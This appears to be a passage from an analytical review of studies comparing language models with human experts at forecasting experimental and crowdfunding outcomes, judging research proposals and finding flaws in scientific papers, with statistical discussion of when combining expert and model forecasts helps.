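The newest models can make useful forecasts without special training. Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, had models propose 288 changes to working programs for eight machine-learning tasks, then ran the changed programs and measured the new scores. Five models predicted each new score after seeing the code, its current score and the proposed change. The best, Claude Opus 5.5, correctly predicted the direction in which the score would move for 82 percent of the proposals, and its predictions had a correlation of 0.70 with the actual changes in score. Half of the proposals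 were meant to lower the score, so the direction may have been easier to predict than for real proposals, which all aim to raise it.

Opus 5.5 somewhat overestimated the size of the changes, as GPT-4 did with social science experiments. When Opus 5.5 predicted a change of 1 unit, the actual change averaged about 0.8. Bansal and colleagues conclude instead that every model underestimated the changes, because an actual change of 1 unit went with a predicted change of only 0.61 units for Opus 5.5. But predictions based on incomplete information should vary less than the results do. For an ideal forecaster whose predictions had a correlation of 0.70 with the results, the figure would be 0.49.

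There were no human forecasts for comparison. The models' accuracy varied widely by task, which suggests where experts might be useful. Opus 5.5's predictions explained 94 percent of the variation in results for detecting toxic comments, but only 39 percent for identifying dog breeds.

### Judging AI safety proposals

Experts did much better than models in *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), a test of judgment about AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote research proposals, and ten safety researchers scored them from 1 to 5. Baig and colleagues then selected 92 pairs of proposals in which one researcher was strongly confident and scored one proposal at least 2 points above the other. However, an answer counts as correct if it matches an expert's preference, and nobody carried out the proposed research.

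Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers would agree with these preferences 77 percent of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with 60 percent, and most of the others were close to chance. Fable 5 agreed with 69 percent of the preferences between proposals written for different questions, which implies that it agreed with only about a quarter of those between proposals written for the same question. Baig and colleagues attribute part of the problem to models giving too much weight to how well a proposal answers its question, which the researchers had been told not to focus on.

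This kind of test cannot detect complementarity because it treats the experts' opinions as the correct answers. If a model disagreed with an expert about a proposal, it would be marked wrong even if it had correctly predicted how the research would turn out.

The results show how noisy a single expert's opinion of a proposal can be. When the researchers first scored proposals written for the same question, their preferences agreed with other researchers' only 53 percent of the time. After pairs had discussed their scores, agreement on the strongly confident preferences was 68 percent. In 17 percent of the disagreements, one of the two had misread the proposal, a mistake that discussion can correct but averaging scores cannot. The experts in Wen and colleagues' study had no such discussion, so they might have done better with one. However, agreement does not guarantee accuracy, since the same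 complicated idea can impress a whole group.

*A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (2026) also uses expert ratings as its standard for judging critiques of positions on AI safety, philosophy and politics. Models with stronger general abilities matched the experts' ratings more closely, but the ratings cannot show whether those models judged any argument better than the experts did.

Experts look less useful when the outcome is measurable. In August 2026 Anthropic reported an experiment in which AI agents and 28 experienced researchers developed methods for correcting known faults in a model's behaviour. The researchers had up to eight hours, and their methods did worse than the agents' best. Starting the agents from the researchers' ideas did not improve the agents' results. This is some evidence that the experts had nothing to add, although the task was to invent methods, not to predict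 which would work.

### A contest on live crowdfunding projects

In *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026) asked people and models to predict how much money 30 technology projects would raise on Kickstarter, a website where the public funds new products. All the forecasters made their predictions between 31 October and 2 November 2025, while the projects were still collecting money, so no model could have seen the answers in training. The researchers filed the predictions publicly before the results came in.

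The models, managers and investors all worked from the same summaries of about 500 words, which GPT-5 had written without the product's name or the amount raised so far. Each model compared every pair of projects twice, once in each order, and its ranking was based on the number of comparisons each project won. The 346 managers divided the same comparisons among themselves, three each, to produce one joint ranking. Three investors with MBA training each ranked all 30 projects on paper, on camera and without digital help.

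The measure of accuracy is the rank correlation between the predicted order and the order of the final sums.

| Forecaster | Rank correlation with funds raised |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (best model) | 0.74 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0.71 |
| Best investor | 0.45 |
| Managers' joint ranking | 0.19 |
| Weakest investor | 0.04 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with best investor | 0.67 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with GPT-5 Mini | 0.77 |

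Gemini ordered 79 percent of the project pairs correctly, compared with 67 percent for the best investor. (The introduction gives roughly 60 percent for the investor, which is too low for a rank correlation of 0.45.) No pairing of a human with a model beat Gemini alone. The only pairing that did was Gemini with GPT-5 Mini, and that gain was not statistically significant.

### Why the investor did not help

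Csaszar and colleagues tried four ways of combining rankings, each giving all members equal weight. The results in the table come from putting both members' scores on a common scale and adding them. Because the investor was less accurate, giving both rankings equal weight added more error than it removed.

The published figures suggest that giving the investor a smaller weight would have raised the correlation at most about 0.001 above Gemini's alone. By the formula used earlier for the average of GPT-4's and laypeople's forecasts, the correlations of 0.74 for Gemini, 0.45 for the investor and 0.67 for their equal-weight combination imply that the two rankings correlated at about 0.58. An equal-weight combination beats Gemini only if that correlation is below about 0.29. With the best possible weights, the limit is 0.45/0.74, or about 0.61, so the investor's ranking would get a little weight.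 Csaszar and colleagues did not fit any weights, and with only 30 projects they could not have estimated them well.

The investor's forecasts contained real information about the projects, but Gemini's seem to have already contained most of it. Among projects that raised similar amounts, the implied correlation between the investor's and Gemini's forecasts is about 0.4, roughly twice that between GPT-4's and the laypeople's. The implied correlation between Gemini's and GPT-5 Mini's rankings is even higher, at about 0.77. Averaging those two models could still improve on Gemini alone because GPT-5 Mini was almost as accurate.

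The comparison also puts the combinations at a disadvantage, because Gemini was the best of about 20 models and nobody knew that until the projects closed. In a second set of 26 projects, the models' correlations were somewhat lower, and their accuracy ranking correlated at only 0.54 with their ranking in the first set. Anthropic's Claude models ranked near the bottom on the first set despite being among the strongest on most benchmarks. An investor choosing a model in advance might have picked a worse one than Gemini, and a combination could then have been more useful.

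How forecasters compare also depends on the measure. Csaszar and colleagues also counted how much money each forecaster's top five projects raised, as a share of what the actual top five raised. The managers reached 85 percent and the best investor only 50, although the investor's full ranking was much better. Such gaps are largely due to one project, which raised about $482,000, roughly 41 percent of the top five's total. A forecaster who left it out could reach at most 59 percent. The paper reports only rank correlations for the combinations, so it does not show whether the managers could have helped a model choose the biggest successes.

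### From ventures to science

Csaszar and colleagues warn of an "augmentation trap", in which letting a human make the final decision worsens a strong model's judgments. Their data support this for equal weighting of human and model judgments on this task. The study does not cover cases where a person steps in only occasionally, or discusses a project with the model before deciding.

The contest is most relevant to the early screening of research proposals, where a panel also ranks short descriptions of projects it knows little about. It is less relevant to predicting whether an experiment will work. The money a project raises depends on what thousands of people find appealing, and language models are trained on a great deal of text about what people like. An experiment's result may depend on a fault in the equipment or an earlier failure that nobody published. A scientist in the field may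 know about such problems, while the investors had only the same 500 words that the models were given.

The investors were also current students or recent graduates of one MBA programme, with earlier careers in fields such as banking, consulting and venture capital. They were not specialists in crowdfunding or in the products they ranked. In both contests, the experts came from roughly the right profession but often had to judge work outside their specialty. A better test of what experts can add would give them cases from their own specialty and let them use knowledge beyond the written description.

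## Finding flaws in scientific papers

Peer reviewers usually judge work in or near their own specialty, and they can draw on anything they know about the field. A review is largely a list of criticisms. An editor who receives two reviews combines the lists and decides which criticisms are right, rather than averaging the reviews as one could average forecasts.

A second reviewer can add to a review even if many of its complaints are false. Suppose a manuscript has ten real flaws. A human reviewer finds five of them and makes one false complaint. An AI finds six, three of which the human also found, and makes four false complaints. Together they find eight flaws (5 + 6 − 3) and make five false complaints. Someone can then check each complaint against the manuscript, which is often quicker than finding the flaw, so nobody has to know in advance whether to trust the human or the AI.

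Recall is the share of real flaws that a reviewer finds, and precision is the share of a reviewer's criticisms that are right. Combining two reviewers' lists of criticisms can never lower recall, and it raises recall whenever the second reviewer finds a flaw that the first missed, so higher recall alone is weak evidence of complementarity. Complementarity also depends on how many false criticisms the combined list contains and how well whoever checks the list can tell them from the correct ones.

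### What scientists thought of the criticisms

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, May 2026) reports the most detailed comparison so far of human and AI reviewers. Forty-five scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers in their own subfields. All the papers had appeared in *Nature* or its sister journals, mostly *Nature Communications*. The human criticisms came from the journals' published reviews. The AI criticisms came from GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro, which read the pre-review manuscripts. The models could also open supplementary files and source code, and search the web outside the publishers' sites.

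The scientists first judged whether a criticism was correct and clearly stated. If it was, they rated its significance as 0, 1 or 2, where 1 covers problems such as typos and 2 means that fixing the problem would meaningfully improve the paper. If a criticism scored at least 1, they also judged whether it came with enough evidence. Kim and colleagues call a criticism "fully positive" if it is correct, is rated 2 for significance and has enough evidence. In the table, the best and weakest humans are the ones the scientist picked for each paper.

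| Reviewer | Correct | Average significance | Enough evidence | Fully positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best human | 92.3% | 1.39 | 92.2% | 48.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 1.61 | 97.1% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 1.53 | 96.5% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 1.56 | 89.5% | 50.2% |
| Weakest human | 79.1% | 1.30 | 89.7% | 36.2% |

GPT-5.2's criticisms were wrong more often than the best human's, but its correct ones were more often important. It led the best human by about 12 points in fully positive criticisms (plausible range 3 to 20), a statistically significant difference. The other two models were not clearly different from the best human on this measure.

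The models could raise at most five criticisms per paper and averaged 4.2, while the human reviewers had no limit and averaged 8.8. Kim and colleagues describe the limit as a stricter bar for the AI, but it may have helped the models, since a reviewer limited to five criticisms has good reason to leave out minor problems such as typos. GPT-5.2 had a higher percentage of fully positive ratings, but the best humans received more of them, 544 compared with 259. An author would have got about twice as many useful criticisms from the best human, along with about three times as many less useful ones.

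A later test suggests that the five-criticism limit did not inflate the models' ratings much. When Kim and colleagues let GPT-5.4 make up to 15 criticisms, it made about twice as many as under the limit, and the share rated fully positive stayed at around 95 percent. But an AI judge gave those ratings, and it was far more lenient than the scientists. It rated 89 percent of GPT-5.2's criticisms as fully positive, compared with the scientists' 60 percent.

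The scientists' ratings were also noisy. Two of them independently rated 908 of the criticisms and agreed on correctness 86 percent of the time, but since most criticisms are correct, they would have agreed about 80 percent of the time by chance. This implies that when one scientist judged a criticism to be wrong, the other agreed only about a third of the time. Pooling works only if someone can remove the wrong criticisms, and the scientists often disagreed about which ones were wrong.

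### Typical mistakes of AI reviewers

Kim and colleagues sorted the scientists' written comments into 16 recurring weaknesses of the AI reviews and six strengths. The most common weakness, with 54 comments, was a lack of knowledge of a field's norms. For example, GPT-5.2 criticised a particle physics paper for giving too little detail for outsiders to reproduce the analysis. The scientist replied that CERN keeps this material internal and that nobody expects the authors to publish it. Another 46 comments were about demands that were too harsh or outside the paper's scope.

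In 37 comments, scientists objected that an AI had said something was missing from a paper when it was there. For example, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote that an air pollution study did not account for a known bias in climate models, although the paper described the correction and gave the equation. An editor can catch this kind of mistake by looking up the passage. Mistakes about a field's norms are harder to catch because the editor has to know the field.

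The AI reviewers were strongest at laborious checking. Scientists praised their statistical and methodological rigour in 45 comments and their reading of source code in 28. One scientist was impressed that GPT-5.2 had compared a paper's equations with its code and found that readers could not tell which version of the method the authors had run. The scientist admitted to not checking code regularly because it takes so long. Human reviewers may therefore miss some flaws for lack of time, even when they have the expertise to find them.

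### Two ways to count overlap

Kim and colleagues measured how often reviewers repeat each other, counting two criticisms as the same if they made the same complaint about the same part of the paper. They had a language model compare about 66,000 pairs of criticisms and corrected the totals for its error rate on pairs that people had labelled. Their two measures of overlap seem to contradict each other.

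One AI reviewer raised 27.1 percent of the criticisms in a human's review, about the same share as a second human raised (25.8 percent).

Pairwise overlap is the share of all possible pairs of criticisms, one from each review, that match. It was about 3 percent for two humans, 5 percent for a human and an AI, and 21 percent for two AIs. It is usually much lower than coverage because each criticism is paired with every criticism in the other review but usually matches at most one. If two reviewers each raise nine criticisms and have two in common, each covers 22 percent of the other's list, but only 2 of the 81 possible pairs match, or 2.5 percent. Human reviewers could therefore repeat about a quarter of each other's criticisms and still have a pairwise overlap of only 3 percent.

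Pairwise overlap also depends on how many criticisms each reviewer lists. If two AIs each raise four criticisms and have three in common, only 3 of the 16 possible pairs match, or 19 percent. Multiplying the pairwise figures by the average list lengths gives a fairer comparison. On average, an AI criticism then has about 0.9 counterparts in another AI's review, and a human criticism has about 0.3 in another human's. By this measure, AIs repeat each other roughly three times as much as humans do, compared with seven times by pairwise overlap. The overlap between AIs is still large, which fits the similarity between models' predictions in neuroscience and social science.

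About 26 percent of the AI criticisms were not raised in any human review of the paper. Of these new criticisms, 82 percent were correct and 48 percent were fully positive. An AI review with four criticisms would therefore contain about one new criticism, and about half of such reviews would contain a new one that was fully positive. The three AIs together missed 41 percent of the humans' fully positive criticisms, though they might have missed fewer if the limit on criticisms had been higher than five.

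### Replacing humans on a panel

Kim and colleagues conclude that AI reviewers are "complements to, not substitutes for, human reviewers". They support this with a simulation that combined the existing reviews of 53 papers into panels of three.

| Panel | Criticisms per paper | Not fully positive | Fully positive and raised by only one reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 humans | 25.8 | 14.6 | 3.9 |
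| 2 humans, 1 AI | 21.4 | 11.5 | 3.9 |
| 1 human, 2 AIs | 17.1 | 8.4 | 3.5 |
| 3 AIs | 12.7 | 5.2 | 1.8 |

The last column leaves out any flaw that two or more reviewers found, even if it were a fatal error that all three AIs noticed. By this measure, replacing one human with an AI loses no useful feedback, and replacing all three loses more than half of it.

The rest of the table allows a rough correction. Including repeats, the panel of three humans raised 11.2 fully positive criticisms per paper, the panel of two humans and an AI raised 9.9, and the panel of three AIs raised 7.5. If two or three reviewers raised each repeated criticism, the human panel raised about 6 to 8 different criticisms per paper, the mixed panel 6 to 7, and the AI panel 4 to 5. The AI panel still does worst, but by a smaller margin than in the table.

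These panels also test replacing human reviewers with AI, whereas complementarity is about adding AI to human reviewers. The better guide is the earlier estimate that adding an AI review to an all-human panel yields about one new, fully positive criticism for every two papers. That is a real gain if someone removes the AI's false complaints.

GPT-5.4 did not filter the criticisms from the three-human panels well. It discarded 64 percent of those that were not fully positive, but also 42 percent of the fully positive ones.

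### Planted errors

Nobody knows how many flaws a real paper has, so nobody can measure a reviewer's true recall on it. Several groups have therefore planted errors in finished papers and counted how many AI reviewers caught.

Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, inserted errors into the equations, claims, arguments and experimental designs of papers from eight subject areas, ranging from econometrics to genomics. GPT-5.5 had the best individual result, catching 71.6 percent of the errors when it ran inside OpenAIReview, an open-source system, and 59.8 percent when it reviewed each paper in a single pass. OpenAIReview goes through a paper passage by passage and keeps a running summary of its definitions and claims, which helps it detect when a later section conflicts with an earlier one. Six models running inside OpenAIReview together caught 83.3 percent.

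For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. GPT-5.5 again caught the most, 71, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven errors that every system missed were all made by deleting text. For example, Litvak deleted one paper's statements about preregistration and about having reported all its measures, and no system flagged either omission. To notice an omission like this, a reviewer has to know what the paper should contain.

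Both studies point out that different models catch different errors, but the models also miss many of the same ones. If the six models tested by Nguyen and colleagues had missed errors independently, fewer than 1 error in 100 would have escaped all six, but about 17 in 100 did. Under the same assumption, close to zero errors would have escaped all of Litvak's systems, but seven did. Some errors are hard for all current models, and adding more models does little to find them.

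Pooling also makes the list of comments much longer. GPT-5.5 caught 71 errors in Litvak's ten papers and made 512 comments, or about 51 per paper. Together, the 11 listed systems caught another 22 errors but made 3,641 comments, many of them presumably repeats. Litvak did not measure how many comments were false alarms, and some must have been about real flaws in the original papers. But when Nguyen and colleagues offered OpenAIReview to the public, users liked more comments than they disliked, and their complaints were mostly about false positives and nitpicking.

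A score on planted errors depends heavily on how hard the errors are to find. Models caught nearly every error in Litvak's first set, so Litvak made a harder one. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), the system Skepthical caught about 71 percent of 177 errors planted in astrophysics papers, but two open-weight reviewers built for machine-learning papers caught less than 3 percent. Almost every system caught more of the blatant errors than of the subtle ones.

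Planted errors may also be easier to spot than natural ones. In *Beyond Imitation*, Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026) used a language model to insert 1,164 contradictions into 257 AI papers. People who checked 50 of the contradictions found that about a third did not flow from the surrounding sentences. An AI reviewer might notice the awkward writing instead of the faulty science.

Neither Nguyen and colleagues nor Litvak gave the same errors to human reviewers, so their results cannot show whether 71 percent is better or worse than a human would do. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) mentions an earlier experiment at a machine-learning conference in which only one of 79 human reviews identified a planted flaw, while GPT-4 could identify some of the flaws. Reviewers at a busy conference may not check every step of a paper, so this is poor evidence of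 what a specialist could find with enough time, but it suggests that ordinary human review would be easy to improve on.

### Humans and AI against the same list of flaws

*PRISM* (Phan Phuoc Loc, Huynh La Viet and colleagues, 2026) compared how well human reviewers and AI systems found real flaws in 600 machine-learning papers. For each paper, a language model collected the flaws that any human or AI reviewer had raised, merged the duplicates and kept those that the manuscript supported. Human reviews contained, on average, 31 percent of the critical flaws on this list. Reviewer2, the best of five specialised AI systems, found 64 percent, and only about 4 percent of the flaws it raised were invalid. The other four systems found between 20 and 35 percent.

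This comparison favours reviewers that raise many flaws. The list used for scoring includes only flaws that some reviewer noticed, so a system that raises many valid flaws supplies much of the list it is scored against. The human figure is for a single review, but conference papers usually have several. If three human reviews each found 31 percent of the flaws independently, together they would find 67 percent, slightly more than Reviewer2. The language model that decided which flaws were valid also agreed with experts only 77 percent of the time.

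Phan Phuoc Loc and colleagues recommend that an AI, Reviewer2, scan papers for flaws and that humans make the final judgment. They did not measure how many flaws a human review and Reviewer2 find together. Based on their averages, the two together could find anywhere from 64 percent of the flaws, if Reviewer2 finds everything the human does, to about 96 percent, if they never find the same flaw.

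### From longer lists to better decisions

No study appears to have shown that a panel of humans and AI makes better decisions about papers than humans alone. Kim and colleagues could not test this, because journals eventually published all 82 papers in their study. A criticism can be correct and useful to the author without affecting whether the paper deserves publication.

Models can predict conference decisions about as well as a single human reviewer. In *ReviewerToo* (2025), a model matched the accept-or-reject decision for 81.8 percent of 1,963 papers, compared with 83.9 percent for the average human reviewer. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026) reports 66 percent for both the model and human reviewers on papers that postdate the model's training data.

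A conference's decision is a poor measure of a paper's quality, though. Kim and colleagues cite a 2021 NeurIPS experiment in which two committees independently judged the same papers, and each rejected about half of the papers the other accepted. As in the test on AI safety proposals, a judge better than the committee would lose marks for disagreeing with it.

Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez (2026), in *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?*, had three models rate 300 papers submitted to the 2026 ICLR conference. All three gave accepted papers higher ratings than rejected ones. But none of them distinguished the papers chosen for talks, the top category, from those accepted as posters, while the human ratings did. The published statistics imply that a randomly chosen accepted paper outranked a rejected one about 92 percent of the time in the human ratings and 79 percent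 in GPT-5.4's, the best of the three. (This assumes 100 accepted and 50 rejected papers, half the stated numbers, because the reported p-values do not fit the full sample.)

Part of this human advantage arises because the conference used the human ratings to make its decisions. The same problem affects a finding in *PRISM*. Human reviewers mentioned more of the critical flaws in rejected papers than in accepted ones, while the AI systems showed no such difference. The human reviewers may have recognised the weaker papers, but their criticisms also helped get those papers rejected.

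*AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest trial of AI reviews, at AAAI-26, a major AI conference. Each of the 22,977 papers in full review received one labelled AI review alongside at least two human reviews. The AI reviews contained no scores or recommendations. The system produced them all within a day, at a cost of less than a dollar per paper. It caught 64 percent of 783 planted errors, compared with 43 percent for a model with a single prompt.

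Among the committee members who answered a survey, 47 percent agreed that the AI review had raised concerns a human would have had difficulty catching, and 49 percent agreed that it had overlooked points a human would probably have caught. These answers suggest that humans and AI find different flaws, but only 14 percent said the AI review had changed their evaluation of the paper. Biswas and colleagues cannot say whether those changes were improvements, because every paper had an AI review and there was no comparison group.

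A randomised experiment at ICML 2026 did have such a group, but tested a much weaker kind of AI help. Kim, Deng and colleagues took 16,877 papers whose authors allowed some AI use and moved a random tenth of them to reviewers who were not allowed any. The other papers could go to reviewers who were allowed to use AI to understand a paper or polish their writing, but not to look for the paper's strengths and weaknesses. Acceptance rates were 27.0 percent under the ban and 26.5 percent without it, and average scores were almost identical.

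In a survey after the conference, 22.5 percent of reviewers banned from using AI admitted using it, and 36.5 percent of those under the looser policy admitted at least one forbidden use. Even with perfect compliance, equal acceptance rates would not show that AI left the quality of decisions unchanged, because the two groups could have accepted quite different papers and the experiment had no independent measure of which papers deserved acceptance.

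Kim, Deng and colleagues describe a randomised trial of AI feedback on draft reviews, covering more than 20,000 reviews at ICLR in 2025. Of the reviewers who received feedback, 27 percent revised their reviews, and judges who did not know which version was which found the revised ones more informative. In January 2026, ICML gave authors private AI comments on about 4,500 papers before the submission deadline, while they could still fix the flaws.

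An experiment that NeurIPS designed for its 2026 conference comes closer to testing a human and an AI working together. It randomly assigns consenting reviewers, separately for each paper, to work alone, consult a language model freely, or consult it with more structured guidance. Senior committee members then assess the reviews without knowing how the reviewers worked. The experiment could show whether AI help improves reviews, but the planned assessments do not measure whether the conference accepts better papers.

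## Whether experts and models err on the same cases

Studies in different fields have measured the overlap between expert and model errors in different ways, so their figures can't be compared directly. The same two forecasters can seem to share nearly all their errors by one measure and none by another.

### What each measure can show

The neuroscience studies compared which questions were hard for experts with which were hard for models. This method suits questions with two possible answers, because wrong answers to them don't differ in size or direction. However, it doesn't measure how much accuracy would improve by combining experts and models. Surprising results also raise the correlation between expert and model difficulty. When an experiment has an unlikely result, experts and models will both tend to pick the wrong abstract, even if they relied on different evidence.

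For numerical forecasts, researchers can subtract the outcome from each forecast and correlate the experts' errors with the models'. This correlation is the r in Bates and Granger's weighting formula. It works well when the outcome is a precisely measured quantity, such as a treatment effect in a large survey experiment, but is easy to misread when the outcome is yes or no.

A joint regression, like the one Hewitt and colleagues fitted to forecasts by GPT-4 and laypeople, shows whether each forecast contains information that the other lacks. But a coefficient can be statistically significant even if combining the forecasts improves accuracy only slightly, and weights fitted to one set of cases are usually less accurate on new cases.

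Peer reviewers do not forecast an outcome, so studies of reviewing counted the criticisms that two reviewers shared. This count leaves out shared oversights, since two reviewers who listed entirely different criticisms may both have missed the same fatal flaw.

### How chance in the outcome looks like shared error

Suppose two perfectly calibrated forecasters use independent clues to predict whether findings will replicate. Each gives half of the findings a 40 percent chance and the other half a 60 percent chance. The true chance is 30 percent when both say 40, 50 percent when they disagree, and 70 percent when both say 60.

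| Measure | Result for these two forecasters |
|---|---|
| Correlation between their errors (forecast minus outcome) | 0.96 |
| Correlation between their forecasts, among findings with the same outcome | −0.04 |
| Coefficients in a joint regression | 1 and 1 |
| Squared error of either forecaster | 0.240 |
| Squared error of their plain average | 0.235 |
| Squared error of the best combination | 0.230 |

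The errors have a correlation of 0.96 because the outcome can only be 0 or 1. Both forecasts are too low, by 0.4 or 0.6, when a finding replicates, and too high by a similar amount when it fails. Most of each error therefore comes from the replication's outcome, which neither forecaster could have known.

*Forecast Collapse in Time-Series Foundation Models* (2026) sets out the standard way to split a forecast's expected squared error into the forecaster's own error and an unpredictable part that no forecast from the same information can remove. In the example, the unpredictable part is 0.23 of each forecaster's total error of 0.24, so each could reduce its error by at most 0.01. The best combination achieves that full reduction. The error correlation of 0.96 is the unpredictable part divided by the total. The forecasters' own errors, measured against the true probabilities, are uncorrelated.

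The correlation of 0.96 is still a correct input to the weighting formula, which gives the right squared error for the plain average. But it doesn't show that the second forecaster is redundant. That depends on how the correlation compares with the ratio of the two error spreads, and chance in the outcome pushes both towards 1. The regression is clearer here because its coefficients show that each forecast keeps its full value when the other is available.

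### When nobody knows how good the model is

Byun and Wilder ask when a scientist who has no record of a model's accuracy can be sure that its forecasts will help. Asking a model for hundreds of forecasts is cheap, and so is comparing them with an expert's. Finding out how accurate they are requires running the experiments. Their theory accordingly treats everything as known except the covariance between the model's forecasts and the truth. (Covariance measures how far two quantities vary together. It equals their correlation multiplied by their two standard deviations.)

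If that covariance is known too, almost any new information from the model helps. Giving the model some weight will improve on the expert's forecast if the part of the model's forecast that can't be predicted from the expert's has any correlation with the truth. This is true even when the expert's and the model's errors are strongly correlated.

If the covariance is uncertain, the remainder might point towards the truth or away from it, and a weight that helps in one case would do harm in the other. Byun and Wilder prove that some positive weight on the model is guaranteed to help exactly when

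γ < δ × u.

Here γ, the shared-error term, is the largest covariance that the two forecasts might have among cases with the same true value, and δ is the smallest covariance that the model's forecasts might have with the truth. The last term, u, is the share of the variance in the truth that the expert's forecasts leave unexplained. The formula assumes that the expert's forecasts have been rescaled so that they are not systematically too extreme or too moderate.

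When γ is zero or negative, any positive δ is enough, so a scientist only needs to be sure that the model has some minimum skill. When γ is positive, a guarantee requires a better model or a worse expert. If the expert already explains nearly everything, u is small, and even a little shared error rules out a guarantee.

Suppose the truth has a variance of 1 and the expert explains 40 percent of it. Then u is 0.6, which is also the expert's squared error. The model's forecasts have a variance of 1 and a covariance of 0.3 with the expert's. If the scientist is sure that the model's covariance with the truth is at least 0.5, the shared-error term is at most 0.3 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.1. This is below the limit of 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, so the condition holds. Adding 0.2 times the model's forecast to the expert's is then certain to reduce the squared error by at least (0.3 − 0.1)² / 1 = 0.04, from 0.60 to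 0.56 or less.

Now suppose the scientist can be sure only of a covariance of 0.25. The shared-error term could be as high as 0.2, above the new limit of 0.15, so no positive weight on the model's forecast is safe. If the covariance were 0.25, adding 0.2 times the forecast would raise the squared error from 0.60 to 0.66. The model might be as good as before, but the scientist cannot know that.

Because γ depends on δ, the condition simplifies. It holds exactly when the model's guaranteed covariance with the truth is greater than its covariance with the expert's forecasts. In the example, the covariance with the expert is 0.3, so the condition holds when the guaranteed covariance is 0.5 but not when it is 0.25. A scientist can measure the covariance with the expert before running any experiments. The more closely a model agrees with the expert, the more evidence of its accuracy the scientist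 needs.

All of this concerns a gain over the expert alone, and the combined forecast can still be much less accurate than the model's. For example, a much better model might have a squared error of only 0.10, with forecasts that have a variance of 0.9 and a covariance of 0.36 with the same expert's. A scientist who could be sure only of a covariance of 0.5 between the model's forecasts and the truth would give the model a weight of about 0.16. The squared error would fall from 0.60 to about 0.45, a large and guaranteed improvement, but using the model alone would have reduced it to 0.10.

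Byun and Wilder extend the result to yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to fund an experiment. Their rule overrides the expert only if doing so is better even under the most pessimistic estimate consistent with what is known. They also show that negatively related errors guarantee a gain even if the errors are not bell-shaped, as long as the model's forecasts rise steadily with the truth. In simulations with an error correlation of 0.8, their method beat the expert only when the expert's forecasts were noisier than the model's.

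### Checking the GPT-5 results

Byun and Wilder then measured error correlations in two existing datasets. On ForecastBench, a set of questions about future events, the correlation between GPT-5's errors and those of expert forecasters was 0.963. On 43 of the survey experiments for which Hewitt and colleagues had collected human forecasts, the correlation was 0.216, using the smaller GPT-5-mini. Byun and Wilder conclude that current models are in the difficult setting, where errors are positively correlated.

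The researchers also tried to make the models err differently by changing the instructions. In some prompts, they told the model to predict the human error and correct for it, to avoid the reasoning people had given, or to ignore the background information. In a contrarian prompt, they asked for "an unreasonable prediction" in the opposite direction from typical forecasters. The correlation became negative in only one of 12 combinations of prompt and dataset, the contrarian prompt on the survey experiments.

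| Dataset and prompt | Human error | Human error after rescaling | Model error | Error correlation | Combined error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ForecastBench, ordinary | 0.514 | 0.154 | 0.451 | 0.963 | 0.154 |
| ForecastBench, contrarian | 0.514 | 0.154 | 0.216 | 0.498 | 0.153 |
| Surveys, ordinary | 0.0104 | 0.00524 | 0.0285 | 0.216 | 0.00510 |
| Surveys, contrarian | 0.0104 | 0.00524 | 0.0351 | −0.338 | 0.00490 |

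The ForecastBench correlation would be hard to interpret even with perfect data. The theorem concerns how the two forecasts vary together among cases with the same true value, but the reported correlation appears to be between their errors (forecast minus outcome). In the replication example, the first measure is −0.04 and the second is 0.96, so the second would make two forecasters who easily meet the condition for a guaranteed gain look like the hardest possible case.

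The data also seem faulty. The experts were superforecasters, so called for their record in forecasting tournaments, yet their squared error was 0.514, about twice the 0.25 that comes from always answering 50 percent. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) reports 0.096 for the median forecast of superforecasters and 0.121 for the general public. Individual forecasts are less accurate than a group's median, but that seems unlikely to explain an error five times as large.

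GPT-5's 0.451 is just as implausible. The Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* gives scores, adjusted for question difficulty, of 0.117 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, and 0.102 for a preview of Grok 4.20. The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that by July 2026 several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, although the human forecasts in that comparison date from 2024.

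When experts and a model both look several times worse than they should, the most likely cause is that outcomes were recorded incorrectly. A wrong outcome gives both forecasters the same false error, which would push the correlation between their errors towards 1. One clue is that the contrarian prompt, which told GPT-5 to be unreasonable, cut its squared error by more than half, as would happen if many outcomes were recorded backwards.

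Another possible explanation is that Byun and Wilder included forecasts for three, five and ten years ahead, which have no outcomes yet. ForecastBench's experts gave one forecast for each question from a prediction market, but eight for each question from a dataset, at horizons from a week to ten years. Judging by the counts that Karger and colleagues report, about 105 of the 181 questions came from datasets and 76 from markets. With an average of eight experts per question, including all eight horizons gives roughly 7,300 forecasts, close to the 7,383 that Byun and Wilder analysed. Neither explanation is certain, but the 0.963 should not count as evidence that experts and GPT-5 make the same mistakes.

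The survey experiments are better evidence. Their outcomes are treatment effects averaged over many respondents, so chance affects them less. The correlation of 0.216 is also close to the 0.2 estimated earlier from the published correlations for GPT-4 and laypeople. Combining the forecasts reduced the squared error by about 3 percent compared with the rescaled human forecasts, or by 6 percent when the model was given the contrarian prompt. The contrarian forecasts were less accurate on their own but seem to have been slightly more useful when combined with the human forecasts.

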